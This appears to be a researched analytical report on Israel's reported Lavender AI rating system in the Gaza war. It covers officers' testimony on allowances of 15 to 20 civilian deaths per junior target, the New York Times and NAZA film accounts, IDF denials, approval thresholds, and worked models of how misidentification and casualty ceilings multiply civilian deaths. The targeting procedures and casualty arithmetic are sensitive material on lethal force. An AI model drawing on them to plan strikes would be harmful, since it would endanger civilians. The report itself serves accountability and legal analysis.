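# Reported civilian casualty allowances and proportionality in the debate over Israel's Lavender system

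## What was reported about Lavender and the number of civilian deaths allowed?

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, that in the first weeks of the Gaza war officers could bomb the home of a junior operative marked by the system even if they expected the strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians as well. A junior operative is a low-ranking member of the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that any such general permission existed and call Lavender a database.

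The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted some 240 on 7 October 2023. Nearly 15,000 Palestinians, most of them women and children, died in the first six weeks of the Israeli campaign (Fortune, 2024). In November 2023, Abraham reported that the army had loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths. His article of 3 April 2024 gave figures and described a system that marked people, whereas the earlier report covered one that marked buildings. The Guardian published its own article that month, but according to Fortune, +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, so the two articles count as one body of testimony.

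### From a rating to a bombed house

Abraham's six sources were intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender was trained on data about known operatives to identify traits they had in common, then searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the rating at which a person became a potential target, so the length of the list depended on their choice. The widely quoted figure of 37,000 people marked was the peak, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B.

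For about the first two weeks, Lavender was used only as an auxiliary aid. Intelligence personnel then checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correctly linked to Hamas, after which the army let officers adopt the lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence. For junior operatives, the only remaining human check on identity was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on this. The figure comes only from him and covers only the identity check; a strike still needed, in his words, "an examination of collateral damage".

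Officers next fed the names into tracking programs. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered his family's house, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. Because the army was looking for people where their families were, usually at night, the question of civilian deaths came up with almost every name. One source recalled adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save costlier ones, and that such a bomb usually brought down the whole house. A junior operative in a high-rise was safer because killing him there would have required a precision weapon.

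### The three legal rules

Most of the argument about these reports is about three rules of the law of war set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The rule of distinction governs whom an attacker may target. Article 48 requires the parties to "distinguish between the civilian population and combatants" and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

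Proportionality limits the harm an attacker may do to civilians when attacking a lawful target. Article 51 prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It sets no numerical limit, and the attacker has to estimate both the harm and the advantage before the attack.

Article 57 imposes duties of care, called precautions, on those who plan an attack. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

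Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but it accepts that customary international law, which binds states even if they have not signed a given treaty, contains rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the military's digital tools put Israeli forces at risk of violating the rule of distinction and the duty to take feasible precautions. A fixed number of permitted civilian deaths also raises the issue of proportionality.

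### Who said 15, and who said 20

The sources described a civilian allowance, which is a ceiling on expected civilian deaths that the army sets in advance for a whole class of target. One of the six officers said that during the initial weeks the ceiling for each junior operative was 20, and another said 15. Abraham does not say at that point which officer gave which figure, but the quotations that follow suggest that the 20 came from A., who served in a target operation room, and the 15 from B. According to the sources, the ceiling covered all suspected junior operatives, including those Lavender had marked, whatever their age or importance. They said nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the lives in his house. A. said that an officer could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, and kill 20 civilians in doing so, "even without special permission".

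It is less clear how long this lasted. A. remembered that the limit was 20 for most of his service and was reduced only later. B. said it was 15 in the first week, though in practice officers hardly counted the people in a house. He said the limit then fell to five, which made attacks difficult because a family at home was often enough to exceed it, before commanders raised it again to a level he did not give. A third officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior operatives went on for only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions.

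These recollections do not fit together well, and Abraham does not reconcile them. The army began adopting Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the bombing of junior operatives was ending at about that time, so the most generous allowance for civilian deaths would barely have overlapped with the least careful identification of targets. If A. is right, the overlap could have lasted for weeks.

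The sources gave much higher figures for senior commanders. They said that the army had several times authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians to kill one battalion or brigade commander. B. cited the 2 December 2023 strike on the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion as an example. Another source said that the army had accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. A paramedic at the site of the Nofal strike counted between 50 and 70 casualties on the first day, and residents went on digging for five days.

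Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the military had authorised no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. For comparison, he quoted Peter Gersten, an American general and former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. Gersten said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians had required special permission from the head of US Central Command, and that the usual allowance when targeting a low-level commander was zero.

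These limits applied to the estimated number of civilian deaths. According to the sources, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so a home of ten in a half-empty district counted as five. The army did not watch the house to check how many people were actually there. One source recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The army also dropped its usual damage assessment after strikes on junior operatives, so officers did not know how many people those strikes had killed.

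Abraham also drew his own conclusions from this testimony. He wrote that thousands of Palestinians died "because of the AI program's decisions", and as evidence of the policy of bombing homes he cited United Nations figures, which showed that 6,120 of the dead in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. These figures show that many families died together, but not which strikes began with a Lavender rating or how many civilian deaths an officer had approved. A.'s remark that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" is an intelligence officer's legal judgment of the policy, and a reader can believe his account of the allowance of 20 without accepting that judgment. Abraham reproduced no written order that sets either allowance.

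### The order that the New York Times described

The New York Times described an order in an investigation published on 26 December 2024. The investigation drew on more than a hundred interviews, and its sources included over 25 people who had vetted targets, according to the Reuters summary in Country News. Commanders issued the order on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack. It directed mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that earlier campaigns had left alone, and it let them risk up to 20 civilians per strike, according to Common Dreams' account of the findings. Earlier limits had been zero or five, and rarely ten, The Jerusalem Post reported. A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the military later removed the daily limit. The army told the Times that it had changed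 its rules of engagement but maintained that it had followed the law, The Forward reported.

Critics of the Times investigation, writing in The Cipher Brief, accepted that commanders had raised the thresholds but objected that the Times made 20 look like a quota that each attack was meant to fill. The distinction is fair, and it applies to +972's figures too, because a ceiling of 20 does not show how many deaths officers expected from an ordinary strike. In its notice on the investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the monitoring group Airwars pointed to 136 strikes that had each killed at least 15 people. Deaths on the scale of the ceiling were therefore not isolated events, though the count does not show whether the target was a junior operative or how many deaths the planners had predicted.

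### The witnesses in NAZA

The third body of testimony is the film *NAZA*, directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor and produced by the Guardian, which premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The directors wrote in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that over three years they had interviewed 24 soldiers at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv, most of them intelligence officers "working behind screens". All spoke on condition of anonymity. The Guardian has said that the group includes people who worked in operations and in the final authorisation of strikes. Zlochin (2026), a critic of the film, quotes and doubts this reply in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. The wider public has had little chance to judge. The Guardian has set the free online release for 7 December 2026, according to C21Media's *The Guardian to release Gaza doc for free on website* (2026).

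The film's title, NAZA, is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Soldiers also use it as a unit, so a strike that kills 15 civilians is "15 Naza". Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that the army gives each potential strike a NAZA number, in which a baby counts the same as an adult. One interviewee in the film recalls that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", as quoted in The National's review (2026). The highest number he could remember being approved was 500 civilians, for an attack on one target. The IDF called that claim "completely false" in a statement that Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reproduces.

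Abraham and Szor conclude that killing civilians was itself the purpose, and they cite an officer who told them, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." An allowance of 20 would show that commanders were prepared to accept 20 deaths, but not that anyone wanted those deaths.

### Agreement, disagreement and shared sources

The accounts agree on the main figure of 20 civilian deaths. It appears in A.'s testimony, in the order that the Times described and in the film, each time for the early part of the war or for the hunt for suspected Hamas operatives in general. +972's sources and the Times also agree that the army accepted far more deaths, about 100 or more, when the target was a senior commander. The figure of 15 and the temporary drop to five come only from B.

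In the Times account, the allowance is less closely tied to Lavender. The order was issued on 7 October, before the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale, and it covered minor military sites as well as people. Officers would have had the same latitude against a junior operative whom an analyst had found by hand. A. implied this when he spoke of anyone who had worn the uniform. The accounts also differ on what the figure of 20 meant. The Times described a power of mid-ranking officers, which sounds like an approval threshold, a level of expected harm above which a more senior commander must decide. +972's sources described a number that replaced individual judgement. The same order could have worked in both ways, as a threshold on paper and as blanket permission in a hurried operations room.

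The Times gave 500 as a daily total for all strikes, whereas the film gives it as the number approved for a single strike. Abraham's sources in 2024 gave no figure above about 300 for a single strike, so the claim of 500 for one strike depends on one anonymous man.

It is hard to say how many separate witnesses support the figure of 20. The +972 investigation and the film share a journalist, and the directors say that they published some of the testimonies "almost immediately" in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. Most of the film's revelations had already appeared in those outlets, according to Screen Daily's review (2026). The directors do not say whether the six officers from the 2024 article are among the film's 24 interviewees, but some of the accounts are strongly similar. One interviewee in the film would rather leave the marking of targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed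 by Hamas"; B. had said in 2024 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another man in the film helped to develop Lavender and felt uncomfortable about it, and the 2024 article quotes a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender and was bothered by the training data. The film probably consists partly of longer testimony from the same people.

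The Times is better corroboration because its reporters did their own interviews, and many more of them. Some of Abraham's officers may also have talked to the paper. Even if all six did, most of its interviews were with other people, though that doesn't establish how many of those people spoke about the limit of 20.

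## What does the IDF deny, and what does it accept?

The IDF denies that it ever gave officers general permission to kill a fixed number of civilians when they struck a junior operative. It accepts that its regulations contain approval thresholds, above which a more senior commander must decide. Much of the dispute is about whether the figure of 20 that the officers remember was such a threshold.

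### April 2024: a database and individual assessments

In April 2024 the IDF answered questions from the Guardian about Lavender. In reply to the claim that the army had adopted Lavender's lists wholesale, it said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives required analysts to examine each person independently and verify that he met the legal definition of a target. The IDF was describing its directives, while +972's sources were describing what officers did, so both accounts could be accurate.

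The IDF also denied using any AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. That contradicts the sources' account of Lavender's ratings. Within days, *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (Davies and McKernan, 2024) reported on footage of a senior official from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, who had spoken in 2023 of using "data science magic powder" to help find Hamas targets. The IDF's later denials are narrower. In 2026 it said that humans alone select targets and approve strikes, and that AI had never selected targets "independently". A program that rated people for officers to choose from would fit the 2026 statement but not the 2024 denial.

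In response to the reported allowance for civilian deaths, the IDF said that its procedures required it to assess the expected harm and military advantage individually for each target, and that it did not make these assessments "categorically". It also denied having "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

The IDF confirmed that it used unguided bombs, which it called standard weaponry, and said that aircraft systems calculated a precise release point for them. This does not address the sources' point that such a bomb usually brought down the whole house, however accurately the pilot dropped it. The IDF also maintained that any member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target, and that this policy had not changed during the war.

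### The replies to the New York Times

After the New York Times described the order of 7 October 2023, the IDF replied that its directives required commanders to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions in every strike, and that any further regulations only added restrictions. On 26 January, the IDF (2025) issued a longer statement that contains most of what it has accepted.

The IDF denied having given a "sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike". It said that every commander had to assess every strike and that no regulation relieved him of that duty. It also said that regulations can shift the power to approve strikes from one level of command to another, and can require higher approval when the estimate of civilian harm passes certain thresholds. It accepted that the Hamas invasion had required "an immediate adjustment" of its regulations. If the order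 that the Times described raised the threshold for mid-ranking officers to 20, the Times's account and the IDF's denial could both be true, because the IDF disputed how sweeping the authority was and gave no figure of its own.

The IDF's denial about senior commanders is also narrow. +972's sources and the Times said the army accepted 100 or more civilian deaths to kill one of them. The IDF replied that it had never authorised an attack that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It acknowledged striking high-ranking figures who were operating with lower-ranking militants from essential military infrastructure, "despite the possibility of multiple casualties". The denial would therefore not cover a strike on a battalion commander in a tunnel with a few of his men.

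Three officers told the Times that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF said that it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It suggested that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. It accepted that officers could not use certain methods of estimating casualties in some phases of the war, and argued that the law requires only what is feasible.

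### The replies to NAZA

On 11 September 2026, the day after the film's premiere, the IDF said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served at all. It added that some of their claims concerned strategy "clearly beyond the knowledge of junior-level soldiers". Three days later it responded to the man who remembered an approval for 500 civilian deaths. According to Ynet, the IDF said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill anything near that number, and that nobody had credibly alleged such a toll from any strike. The second point is weaker than the first, because a strike can kill far fewer people than its planners were prepared to accept.

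The IDF issued a fuller rebuttal on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quoted its seven points, one of which deals with the allowance. The IDF said binding directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and gave as examples the film's figures of 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. This is again a statement about directives, so it would be false if the order of 7 October allowed such strikes outright, but still true if officers habitually treated a written threshold as permission.

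The IDF also said that it assesses the results of its strikes, and that these assessments had led it to review hundreds of incidents. Abraham's sources had claimed, more specifically, that the army skipped its usual damage assessment after strikes on junior operatives. Hundreds of reviews do not rule that out, because the IDF says it carried out tens of thousands of targeting missions in the war.

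The military has not softened its position since. In November its chief legal officer, Major General Itai Ofir, called the film's allegations disconnected from reality (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘The film distorts reality’*).

### How an approval threshold works

A military official told i24NEWS (2026) that the film's witness had probably confused an authorisation threshold with permission to kill that many civilians. The two are easy to confuse because both use the same estimate and the same number.

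With a threshold, planners first estimate how many civilians the strike will kill. If the estimate is above the limit for the commander at their level, he has to pass the decision to a superior. If it is below, he may decide himself, but he still has to ask whether the deaths would be excessive for this particular target, and whether a different weapon, hour or warning would reduce them.

Suppose a mid-ranking officer's limit is 20 civilian deaths. Planners expect one strike to kill a junior operative and 18 civilians, and another to kill a brigade commander and 25 civilians. If the limit is a permission, the officer can order the first strike without further thought. If it is a threshold above which a superior must decide, the officer must still refuse the first strike if he judges 18 civilian deaths excessive for one low-ranking fighter. His superior may approve the second.

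Charles Wald and Geoffrey Corn made this argument in a Cipher Brief reply to the Times. Wald is a former deputy commander of US European Command, and Corn was the US Army's senior law of war adviser, according to Daily Alert (2025). They argued that a threshold cannot show whether an attack is lawful, since an attack may be disproportionate below it or proportionate above it. They considered it a safeguard because it sends the most dangerous decisions to the commanders with the most experience and the widest view of the campaign. They saw nothing unusual in delegating more authority for a ground war involving some 100,000 Israeli troops, and they complained that the Times had left out the strikes that commanders called off.

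Wald and Corn are right that thresholds exist to send risky strikes to senior commanders. But if that protects civilians, raising a threshold removes the protection from every strike between the old limit and the new one. That range was wide by the Times's account, since the earlier limits had rarely reached ten civilians. Wald and Corn defended the change as a response to the scale of the war. Their confidence in how commanders used this authority rests partly on briefings the IDF gave them during a visit to Israel.

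### Did officers treat the number as permission?

A.'s best-known remark is that an officer could kill 20 civilians "even without special permission". That would also be true if 20 were the threshold above which a superior had to approve a strike. His more damaging claim is that nobody weighed a junior operative's value against the lives in his house. The IDF answers that intelligence staff would not have seen the commander weigh them. A. served in a target operation room, which is closer to the decision than an analyst would be, although his exact part in approvals is unclear.

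B.'s recollection that attacks became difficult once the limit fell to five is more revealing. If the limit only determined when officers needed a superior's approval, they could have referred strikes above it. Perhaps they did and the superiors refused, or perhaps referring a strike on a junior operative took too long to be worthwhile. B. at least remembered the limit as stopping strikes.

The film's directors wrote in +972 Magazine that intelligence personnel knew the "NAZA approvals" had no connection to targets of significant military value. Their summary does not describe how a commander reached any particular decision.

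Reporting by The Jerusalem Post, which is more sympathetic to the army, also points to numbers tied to the type of target. In September 2026, its article *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* recalled the paper's earlier reporting on cases in which the IDF set "some kind of minimal formula" for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official. The paper stressed that the formula never meant automatic approval. Yet the IDF had told the paper in December 2024 that it had no fixed casualty ratios. A figure that rises with the target's rank already includes a judgement about the military value of killing someone of that rank, and a commander with many strikes to approve could easily treat the proportionality assessment as done.

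The best evidence for the IDF would be strikes that commanders refused because the target did not justify the expected civilian deaths, even though those deaths were below the limit. Defence sources told Ynet that officers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets over proportionality or the possible presence of hostages. This supports the claim that commanders used their discretion, but it does not show how often they did so for junior operatives in the first weeks of the war, when the reported allowance was highest.

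The IDF's explanations make it likely that the number was formally a threshold. For what happened below it, the public has to weigh the officers' testimony against the IDF's description of its rules.

### The comparison with American practice

The American equivalent, called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, also determines who may approve a strike. Abraham's contrast with the campaign against Islamic State therefore holds even if the IDF is right that its own number was only a threshold. General Gersten said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians went up to the head of US Central Command, whereas the Times reported that a mid-ranking Israeli officer could approve one that put 20 at risk.

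Before the Lavender reports, Lattimer drew a similar contrast in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (2023). He concluded from a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp that the IDF's tolerance for civilian casualties was "multiples greater" than that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. That strike targeted Ibrahim Biari, a battalion commander, so it provides little evidence about the allowance for a junior operative. One strike is also weak evidence of a policy, particularly when the planners' estimate is not public.

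The IDF rejects such comparisons altogether. In its replies to the Times, it argued that no other democracy had faced an enemy on its border with these capabilities, hundreds of kilometres of tunnels under a civilian population, and more than 250 hostages. It said that earlier rounds of fighting in Gaza were no guide either, because Israel had then wanted only to weaken Hamas and now meant to dismantle the group. It argued that the same rules "yield different outcomes" when the realities differ.

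These differences help to explain why the army attacked so many more targets, but they explain less well why it would accept more civilian deaths for each low-ranking fighter. The urgency of repelling an invasion justifies quick decisions about armed men near the border fence. It is a weaker justification when the target is at home with his family at night, where +972's sources said the army looked for junior operatives. The IDF could reply that every fighter matters more when the aim is to destroy the whole organisation, though that would not settle whether the law allows this reasoning.

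### What the witnesses were in a position to know

The official who spoke to i24NEWS divided targeting into seven stages. Analysts gather intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. Operational planners then choose the weapon and timing, and military lawyers review the plan. An operational commander approves or rejects the strike. Staff check the latest surveillance before the attack, and another unit assesses the result afterwards. According to the official, all the film's witnesses worked in the first stage. Such an analyst might see a high early estimate of civilian casualties and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, even though planners had since lowered the estimate by changing the weapon or narrowing the target.

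The official had not seen the full film. Two weeks earlier, the IDF had said it could not establish whether the witnesses had served at all, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that they had all worked in the first stage. The IDF was more careful in its October rebuttal, saying that the interviewees "usually" described early stages. It based the rebuttal on public reports and the account of a representative who had attended a screening. The filmmakers had not put their allegations to the IDF before publication and declined to give it a copy, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026).

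The Guardian disputes the IDF's description of the witnesses. In a reply summarised in i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the newspaper said some of them took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes. It said it had checked the testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. The NAZA team spoke to more than 100 sources, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026).

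Zlochin finds this unconvincing because the Guardian's headlines had described the film as being about intelligence officers, and the directors wrote that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers. But some of the other witnesses could have approved strikes. The directors also describe an officer who listened to families in their homes and then "gave the clearance to bomb them". Zlochin objects that intelligence officers do not make the final decision, and it is unclear whether this officer's clearance was final.

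The IDF's objection is a serious problem for the claim of 500 deaths, because an analyst could easily be wrong about the final estimate for a particular strike. It is less of a problem for the figure of 20. A standing limit would have had to be widely known among the people who prepared targets, since they would have used it to decide which houses to put forward.

### The records that remain closed

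The IDF complained that the film cited no directives or contemporaneous records, and gave no dates or places for the strikes it described. The military itself holds the records that could confirm or refute the testimony, and several important ones are not public:

- The text of the orders of 7 and 8 October 2023, and the threshold for each rank of commander. In January 2025 the IDF explained how thresholds work without giving their values.
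- The number of civilians and combatants killed in the strikes at issue. i24NEWS noted on 7 December 2026, the day the Guardian put the film online, that the IDF had yet to release it.
- How often officers overrode the recommendations of AI tools, which the IDF had also not disclosed by that date.
- The reasoning behind the strikes that killed Biari and Wisam Farhat, the Shuja'iya battalion commander. The Jerusalem Post's *Who is responsible for answering lingering IDF questions on Gaza strikes?* recounts that the paper's military correspondent asked about both in December 2024 and at least twice more. Officials sometimes refused to give specifics and sometimes said they did not know. Its editor, who calls the IDF the most humane army in the world, was still asking in September 2026 who was responsible for getting him an answer.

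## How does a civilian allowance multiply the harm of a wrong identification?

If an army misidentifies a man as a militant, it kills one civilian by striking him while he is alone, but bombing his house under an allowance of 20 civilian deaths can kill as many as 21 civilians without killing a militant. How often that happened depends on how often targets were misidentified, and the only public figure for that is 10 percent.

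### Where the 10 percent comes from

The 10 percent error rate comes from the manual check that Abraham's sources described, which covered a random sample of several hundred marked people. With a sample of 300, chance alone would shift the result by only three or four percentage points either way. The check measured the share of marked people who had been misidentified, not the share of all Gazans. Ten percent of the 37,000 people on the list at its longest is 3,700, or less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's population. An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point infers from the same two numbers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. That inference is reasonable, but the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

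It is less clear what the checkers counted as an error. Abraham writes that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", but then describes the other 10 percent as people outside the military wing altogether. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of these people as correct identifications, and fewer than 90 percent of the names would have been lawful targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that looks for men of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political or administrative apparatus. An analyst could learn little from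 its results about whether he may attack them.

The error rate would also have depended on the rating threshold officers set. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the lists filled with police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds names with weaker evidence. Suppose 90 percent of 20,000 names are correct, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 more, of which 60 percent are correct. The share of correct names on the longer list then falls to 80 percent.

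According to B., most of the mistakes involved phones. An operative gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person in his house with his family. Checking whether the named person belongs to Hamas could miss this error, because the name may be right while someone else is carrying the phone. Human Rights Watch also considers a phone an unreliable proxy for a person, since people in a war zone may suddenly change numbers or devices.

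Bombing people at home may have further raised the share of mistakes. A wrongly marked civilian had no reason to avoid his house, whereas one source said that targets sometimes slept elsewhere, "say underground". If a list contains 90 operatives and ten civilians, and half of the operatives stay away from home while all of the civilians return, the tracking software finds 45 operatives and ten civilians. Civilians then make up 18 percent of the people it finds.

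Other practices would have reduced the error. Officers told the New York Times that verification varied from unit to unit, and some said they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his involvement in the armed wing. Abraham's sources said the first few thousand people in the tracking programs included Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. The army probably had better evidence against many of them than against the people it added later. The share of people bombed who were wrongly identified could therefore be above or below 10 percent, but it was probably higher where officers took names straight from the list.

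In Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, an American commentator wrote that 90 percent accuracy was far better than he would have guessed, and suspected that US forces had been wrong more often in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen. He offered no figures. He may be right, but a less accurate army can still kill fewer civilians if it strikes low-ranking suspects only when nobody else is near them.

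### Civilians killed for each militant

Let p be the share of targets who really are militants, and let c be the number of bystanders who die in each strike, meaning civilians other than the person aimed at. Assume that every target is present and dies. An average strike then kills p militants and c bystanders. It also has a probability of 1 − p of killing a target who was himself a civilian. The number of civilians killed for each militant killed is therefore:

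(c + 1 − p) / p

With p = 0.9 and c = 20, 100 strikes would kill 90 militants, ten misidentified men and 2,000 bystanders. That is 2,010 civilians, or about 22 for each militant. The ten wrong strikes would account for 210 of the civilian deaths, compared with ten if no bystanders were killed. The table gives the results for other values of c.

| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed in 100 strikes | Civilians killed in the ten wrong strikes | Civilians killed per militant |
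|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,010 | 210 | 22.3 |
| 15 | 1,510 | 160 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 110 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 510 | 60 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

These are illustrations, not estimates of Gaza's dead. An allowance is a ceiling, and the average strike may have killed far fewer people. A.'s own example was a house with one operative and ten civilians.

With an allowance this large, most of the civilians die in strikes on real militants. Removing all ten wrong strikes from the first example would save 210 civilians, while halving the number of bystanders killed would save 1,000. If half of the targets were wrong, civilian deaths from 100 strikes would rise only from 2,010 to 2,050, but militant deaths would fall from 90 to 50, so the army would kill 41 civilians for each militant.

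*Modeling civilian and militant casualties in asymmetric wars* (Kress and MacKay, 2025) presents a model of the war with a similar structure. It divides military actions into effectively targeted ones, a share called β, and indiscriminate ones. When militants are a small part of the population, the model gives (1 − β) / β civilian deaths per militant by the time the militant force has gone. This is the formula above with c set to zero, although β and p measure different things. In the model, raising β from 0.90 to 0.91 cuts civilian deaths by about 11 percent. With 20 bystanders in every strike, the same improvement in p cuts civilian deaths per militant by only about 1 percent, so a more accurate Lavender would have done little for civilians if the army had kept bombing full houses.

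Lowering the civilian allowance spares bystanders partly by preventing strikes, which is a military disadvantage. B. complained of this when his limit fell to five. The Times reported that on 5 November 2023 the military leadership began to require special permission for strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. This halved the earlier limit.

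Warnings can also save bystanders but let the target escape. In 2014, before striking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, the military phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the house. Everyone escaped, including him. In October 2023 the military bombed him without warning at his siblings' home, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother.

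### Discounting the military advantage for doubt

Misidentification also distorts a commander's proportionality judgement before a strike. If he treats every marked man as a confirmed militant, he credits each strike with the full military advantage of killing a militant and does not count the target's own death as a civilian loss. If one target in ten is a civilian, he overstates the advantage and understates the harm.

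Suppose a commander would accept at most N bystander deaths to kill a man he knew to be a militant. If the probability that the man is a militant is only p, the expected advantage is worth pN bystander deaths instead of N. The expected civilian harm also rises by 1 − p, the probability that the target is himself a civilian. Simple linear weighing then lowers the limit to:

pN − (1 − p)

For N = 20 and p = 0.9, the limit is 17.9, so the commander should refuse a strike that he expects to kill 18 bystanders. If p is 0.5, the limit falls to 9.5.

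The law states no such formula, and whether law or ethics requires any discount for doubt is a separate dispute. If linear weighing were the only rule, then with N = 20 it would absurdly permit an attack on a man standing alone in a field who had a 5 percent chance of being a militant. The rule of distinction and the duty to verify targets prevent that result.

The discount for a 10 percent error rate is modest, and a commander who ignored it would often reach the same decision. But that rate is an average, and the chance of error can vary widely among the people on a list. One of Abraham's sources said the army treated mistakes "statistically", so an officer who was unsure about a particular man could go ahead because the list as a whole was good enough. The same allowance then applied to a man far above the rating threshold and a man barely over it, although there was more doubt about the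 second.

### Targets who were not at home

The worked example assumed that every target was in the house when the bomb fell. One of Abraham's sources said that he had "many times" attacked a house when the person was out. Another described a target whom the army located at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were in the building.

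Eight officers also told The Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, but officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. He had left and survived, and the strike killed two women.

When the target is absent, a strike kills bystanders without any military gain. If targets are present in only 80 of the 100 strikes, at the same rate for correct and mistaken identifications, 72 militants die instead of 90. The strikes still kill 2,000 bystanders, along with eight misidentified men, so the toll rises from about 22 civilians per militant to about 28. The limit from linear weighing also falls, from 17.9 to 14.3, because the commander has to discount the military advantage for the chance that the target is absent.

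Nobody outside the military knows what share of targets were absent. The army may not know either if, as Abraham's sources said, it had stopped checking whether strikes on junior operatives killed the target. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked by listening to relatives' phone calls.

### Estimating who was in the house

A civilian allowance limits the deaths that planners expect, so the protection it gives depends on how accurately they count the people at risk. According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times, officers routinely relied on a simple model that took the number of people living in a building before the war and reduced it by the neighbourhood's evacuation rate. To estimate that rate, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels.

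The army had better ways to find out who was near a target. Officers sometimes hacked the target's phone to listen to the people around him, or traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Two people quoted by the NZ Herald also described software that analysed drone footage alongside phone signals. But the Times's sources said officers often lacked the time for the more sophisticated surveillance, particularly when pursuing low-ranking militants early in the war.

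The simple model can fail in several ways. Phones go offline when the power or network fails, even though their owners are still there. Signals can place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood. Displaced families crowd into the houses that remain. The pre-war figures may also have been old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website that matched a ten-year-old census, though it could not confirm how the military used the data. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after a census that old, and that young children may not carry phones.

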